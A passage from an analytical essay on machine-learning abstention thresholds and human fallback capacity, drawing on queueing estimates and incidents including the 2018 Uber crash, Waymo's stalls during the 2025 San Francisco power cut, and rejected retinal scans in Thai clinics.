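Chow's rule also treats F as fixed, although each abstention adds to the fallback's workload. Suppose a system receives 100,000 easy inputs a day and is unsure about 2% of them. At 30 seconds each, those 2,000 inputs take about 17 hours to review, which three people on eight-hour shifts can manage. If the system is unsure about 10%, the reviews take about 83 hours. Three people would then fall behind by another 59 hours of work every day. (These percentages are invented, since nobody appears to have published the rate for natural inputs.)

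Delays start to grow well before the reviewers reach their limit. A reviewer who needs 30 seconds per case on average can handle 120 an hour. If arrivals and review times both vary at random, a standard queueing formula gives the average time to an answer as 1/(120 − n) hours, where n is the number of cases arriving per hour. Each extra case also delays others, so it adds 120/(120 − n)² hours of delay in total.

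| Cases per hour | Average time to an answer | Total delay added by one more case | Best confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 99.8% |
| 108 | 5 minutes | 50 minutes | 95% |
| 114 | 10 minutes | 200 minutes | 80% |

The last column assumes that an error is as bad as 1,000 minutes of delay, that the reviewer is always right and that the network's confidence is accurate. At 108 cases an hour, an engineer who used the average time to an answer as the delay from abstaining would count 5 minutes instead of 50, and would set the threshold at 99.5% instead of 95%. That would send more cases to a reviewer who is already struggling. At 120 cases an hour or more, the queue keeps growing.

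The best threshold for one input depends on how many others are waiting for an operator. A classifier that scores one input at a time has no information about the queue, so another part of the system has to monitor it. Abstentions also tend to come in clusters, because the same fog or faulty camera can affect thousands of inputs. An attacker could also cause a surge of abstentions, which is one way to create the needless work for operators that Ledda and colleagues warn about.

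### The Uber crash of 2018

Xu, Ruan and Huang mention incidents involving Tesla and Uber to support their argument, but the Uber crash fits only part of it. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* reports that an Uber test car struck a woman walking across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018. She died at the scene. The car was driving itself, and the operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and intervene in an emergency.

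The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed how the car's software classified the woman, who was pushing a bicycle:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between not moving and along the next lane |
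| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

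The changing labels could mean that the network was unsure, with small margins throughout, or that it was confident in one wrong label after another. The label "other", for an unknown object, worked somewhat like an abstention, but the fallback was poor because the software treated such an object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Slowing down for anything it couldn't identify would have been safer.

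The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for a second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The operator got no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 12 feet away.

Better predictions would have left enough time to stop. From 45 miles an hour, the car needed roughly 42 metres to stop within the software's braking limits, and it was about 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact. So the main failures were the discarded tracking history, the wrong predictions and the braking restrictions. The car's uncertainty about what it had detected did not trigger an attempt to hand over control.

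The crash does support the other part of Xu, Ruan and Huang's argument, that people who supervise a capable machine may stop watching. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and up about 5 seconds later. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

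She therefore took about a second to go from looking at the road to turning the wheel. One emergency isn't enough to establish how long drivers usually need, but an alert 0.2 seconds before impact was too late to help. At 44 miles an hour, the car covered about 65 feet every second. A useful warning has to give the driver time to look up, understand the scene, choose what to do and turn the wheel.

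The woman was probably easier to recognise in person than in the dashboard video, where she appears only about 2 seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found visibility considerably better than in the recording. An attentive driver might have seen her early enough to brake.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, better illustrates what needless doubt might do to a large system. It affected nearly a third of the city and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's robotaxis treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before going.

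In a filing with the state regulator, Waymo (2026) explains that the cars wait until they get an answer, which usually comes quickly. Some lights had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and the answers slowed down. Some cars waited for answers at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

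Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after more than 96% of these the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops were due to heavy traffic or other drivers' behaviour rather than dark signals. The cars also passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. If all 70 were on duty, each request took 30 seconds, and all 829 cars requested help at once, the operators would need 12 rounds to answer every request. The last cars would wait six minutes, and about two thirds would wait more than two minutes. The same staff could handle 829 requests spread over an afternoon.

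Waymo's account suggests that uncertainty caused many of the delays, but it doesn't establish that the inputs were uncertainty examples. Most drivers can recognise an unlit traffic light, but deciding when to enter a crowded junction without working lights is harder, and drivers may disagree about it. Waymo says its cars can confidently recognise inactive signals in most contexts. It added the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, so some requests may have come from a cautious rule instead of a low confidence score.

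It's also hard to count how many stops were needless. California defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least 120 seconds from which the car can't continue without outside help. Waymo points out that without an expert review of each stop, you can't always be certain the help was necessary. If a remote worker answers "yes, go", the car's plan may have been right, but the answer doesn't show how easy the decision was.

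The harm went well beyond delayed passengers. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account:

- An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. came up against a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late.
- A fire crew on its way to a working fire found a Waymo car blocking the street. A dispatcher who called the company was on hold at 5:45 p.m. and still on hold at 5:53.
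- Seven incidents involved stopped cars blocking public transit, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late.
- Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's line for emergency services, which took two hours and 36 minutes in all. One person spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

The city counted 42 reported incidents with autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The city acknowledges that its records can't neatly separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. At about 2:20 p.m., another Waymo car had blocked firefighters at the burning substation that caused the power cut. A shortage of remote workers is unlikely to explain that incident, because it happened well before the surge in requests.

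The power cut that kept Waymo's remote workers busy also kept emergency services busy. The city's dispatchers received 3,978 calls that day, about 40% more than average, and few of those calls involved autonomous vehicles. A minute on hold therefore did more harm than on an ordinary Saturday. In terms of Chow's rule, the power cut increased the number of abstentions, the time each one took and the harm from each minute of delay.

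Stopped robotaxis also blocked each other, according to a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, so clearing the road could mean moving particular cars first. A queueing formula that treats every stop as a separate request would not account for this, because one unanswered request can hold up other cars whose own software is confident.

Suspending the service didn't clear the streets quickly. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars, and that emergency workers had moved cars in two other cases. The city counts at least four such cases. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo and city officials agreed that companies rely too much on emergency workers to remove disabled vehicles.

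Koopman described the episode as an "operational management failure", apparently not a software failure in the cars. That seems mostly right. Requesting confirmation at a strange junction is sensible if somebody answers within a few seconds. Waymo had tested this approach in smaller power cuts, but with a fleet of hundreds of cars, it needed a plan for many of them requesting confirmation at once.

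Waymo has since added alerts for sudden increases in requests about broken signals. It can also mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes a Waymo director who said that cars at dark lights in a regional outage no longer need to contact remote assistance.

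Giving the cars information about a power cut is better than lowering the confidence threshold for the whole fleet. A power cut makes it more likely that a signal that looks dark really is dark, so the information should reduce a car's uncertainty for a good reason. But it doesn't help the car detect a cyclist who is about to cross. If the car no longer sends a query about the junction as a whole, its other checks have to be good enough to catch such hazards.

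### A correct stop and a wrong answer

A person who answers promptly can still be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on the clear morning of January 12, 2026. A school bus had stopped for students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. State law requires oncoming vehicles to stop in this situation, and a Waymo car was the first to do so.

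The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed it illegally. There was no crash. When the investigators published their preliminary account in March 2026, they had not yet determined the probable cause.

The car asked for help either because the system was unsure or because a rule required confirmation. Flashing lights and extended stop arms should be easy to recognise in daylight for anyone with a good view, but the agent got it wrong, and the other drivers may have missed the signals or ignored them. We can't say this input was easy for people without knowing what the agent saw and testing other people on the same view.

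The car would have been safer staying where it was. The request gave a person the chance to replace a correct action with a wrong one. In the modified version of Chow's rule, h is the rate of such human errors. If the remote worker is wrong 4% of the time and F/E is 1%, the system should abstain when its confidence is below 95%, not 99%.

The system can also require more evidence for a "no" than for a "yes". A car that wrongly waits behind a bus with inactive signals loses some time, but a car that wrongly passes a bus with active signals may hit a child. A single "yes" could be enough to keep the car waiting, while a single "no" would not be enough to send it past a bus that its own sensors suggest is loading children. A second reviewer would help, though this would make the queue longer.

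### Rejected eye scans in Thailand

Medical screening usually allows more time for the fallback, but needless abstentions can still burden patients. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied a Google system that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Over eight months, they regularly visited 11 clinics in Thailand to watch screenings and interview the nurses who carried them out. They found a tension between the image quality the system required and what busy clinics could provide.

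*AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, an article about AI in hospitals, reports that the system rejected more than 20% of the photographs without grading them, partly because of variable lighting. A review in Retinal Physician gives a range of 8% to 39% for a screening study at several sites in Thailand. At those rates, a clinic that takes 100 photographs a day would send between 8 and 39 of them to the fallback, so it can't plan its staffing from the system's accuracy alone.

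At first, the study's rules automatically sent patients with ungradable photographs to an eye specialist. For some, this meant another trip and another day off work. According to Fudzilla (2020), a technology news site, nurses were frustrated when they believed a rejected scan showed no disease and the appointment was unnecessary. They sometimes wasted time retaking or editing photographs.

The nurses' opinions are weak evidence that these were easy inputs. Beede and colleagues found that some nurses could read the photographs better than others. A nurse may correctly see no obvious damage in a dark photograph but be unable to rule out damage in the part too dark to see. To test for uncertainty examples, researchers would have to show the rejected photographs to several specialists and check whether they agreed quickly and confidently.

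The system also rejected photographs for poor image quality, which isn't the same as a small margin between disease labels. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede explains that blur or dark areas might hide parts of the eye needed for a definite result. A system with a quality check can reject a photograph even if the disease classifier would have given it a clear label, and the consequences for the patient are the same as if the classifier had been unsure.

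The researchers responded by having specialists review the ungradable photographs alongside the patients' medical records before deciding whether a referral was necessary. This took up specialists' time, but it spared patients some needless travel, missed work and anxiety without making the system accept worse photographs. It is probably safer than relaxing the quality check, since patients could lose their sight if serious disease is missed.

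Published accuracy figures can leave out the inputs that a system rejects. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a review of eye-screening studies, cites an earlier finding that about 31 studies excluded ungradable images from their results. Suppose a system rejects 200 of 1,000 photographs and classifies 95% of the rest correctly. It has classified 760 correctly, or 76% of the total, but a study that excludes the rejected photographs would report 95%.

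### Reviewers who stop heeding alerts

A fallback that relies on people can also get worse when they stop taking its requests seriously. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* describes an example at Duke University's hospital, where an older system showed pop-up warnings about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Staff received so many warnings that they learned to ignore them. In a project that started in 2016, Duke researchers tried to replace these with better-targeted alerts to rapid response nurses, who then informed the doctors.

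That history isn't a controlled experiment, and the alerts were about patients' health, not a classifier's doubt. But the same thing could easily happen with needless abstentions, because reviewers learn from them that checking is usually pointless. Suppose the correct answer to 98 of every 100 confirmation requests is "yes". A reviewer who clicks "yes" without looking is right 98% of the time and works faster than a careful colleague. A manager who looks only at speed and overall accuracy might prefer the careless reviewer.

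Underconfidence makes errors rarer among the cases that reviewers see. Suppose a system sends them 200 wrong labels and 800 right ones a day, so one case in five needs correcting. If the network becomes unsure about another 4,000 inputs a day that it labels correctly, only one case in 25 needs correcting. Reviewers then have five times as many cases to check for the same 200 errors, and much less reason to expect a mistake in each one.

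If their miss rate then rises from a hypothetical 5% to 30%, the number of errors that get through rises from 10 to 60 a day. The extra abstentions would have made the system less safe, even though none of the additional inputs was an error. Both the cost of the fallback and its chance of failing can therefore rise with the number of requests, so engineers should measure both at busy times.

Designers sometimes deal with false alarms by delaying or suppressing alerts, as Uber did with its one-second delay. This can reduce the burden on the operator, but it uses up time in a real emergency. Where possible, it is better to build a system that produces fewer false alarms, since the remaining alerts can then go out immediately.

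### What safety engineers need from an uncertainty score

Researchers often cite safety as a reason to study uncertainty, but they less often explain how a confidence score makes a whole system safer. Aravantinos and Schlicht called this connection "still very vague" in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (2020). The paper focuses on automated driving and compares uncertainty estimates with the methods in ISO 26262, a safety standard for the electronics and software in road vehicles.

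Under this standard, engineers start with the whole car. They identify hazards, such as hitting a pedestrian, set safety goals to prevent them, and grade each goal from A to D, where D requires the most rigour. They then divide the goals into requirements for individual parts. A neural network can't be safe or unsafe by itself in this framework, because the danger from its errors depends on what the rest of the car does.

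If engineers can't make a part reliable enough in advance, they add a safety mechanism that works while the car is running. Aravantinos and Schlicht describe three steps:

1. List the faults that could lead to a dangerous failure.
2. Find a way to detect each fault when it happens.
3. Decide how the system will react.

An uncertainty score belongs in the second step. A fault is either present or absent, so the exact confidence matters only for deciding which. The list of faults has to be specific enough to separate "pedestrian mistaken for a car" from "car mistaken for a pedestrian", because their consequences differ and a score that catches most mistakes could still miss the fatal ones.

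Engineers usually use such mechanisms for random hardware faults and expect to reproduce and fix software faults. Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that neural networks behave a little like unreliable hardware, because a slight shift in a pedestrian's position can change the output. The alternating labels in the Uber crash show how much this can matter when other software depends on a stable answer. A detector that checks each moment separately might miss such changes, since the system could assign each label with high confidence.

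They recommend measuring the share of faults that the score detects, which ISO 26262 calls diagnostic coverage. In the earlier invented count of 9,000 human-easy images, the network made 135 errors, and 90 of them were below its threshold, so the threshold caught 67% of the errors. This figure doesn't count the 360 correct answers that the threshold also withheld, so a system that abstained on every image would have a diagnostic coverage of 100%.

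For uncertainty examples, a safety case (the documented argument that a system is safe enough) should also include the false-alarm rate. In the same count, the threshold withheld about 4% of the right answers. That figure is useful only alongside the number of inputs and the time each review takes. A 4% rate could be harmless at ten images an hour but unmanageable at ten thousand.

Aravantinos and Schlicht treat the reaction to a fault as something the system's architects can decide independently of the machine-learning engineers. The San Francisco case shows the weakness of this division. The architects need to know how many requests the software might generate at once, including during a power cut, and the machine-learning engineers need to know how many the remote workers can answer. Testing each car separately can't show whether the whole fleet will get answers in time.

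Some rules for autonomous vehicles now directly cover the fallback. KQED reports that a California law requires operators, from July 1, 2026, to have a phone line on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds. SFMTA wants the state to also require emergency plans that account for a company's fleet size and past performance. It wants companies to rehearse these plans with public agencies in tabletop exercises and, if an agency asks, on the road.
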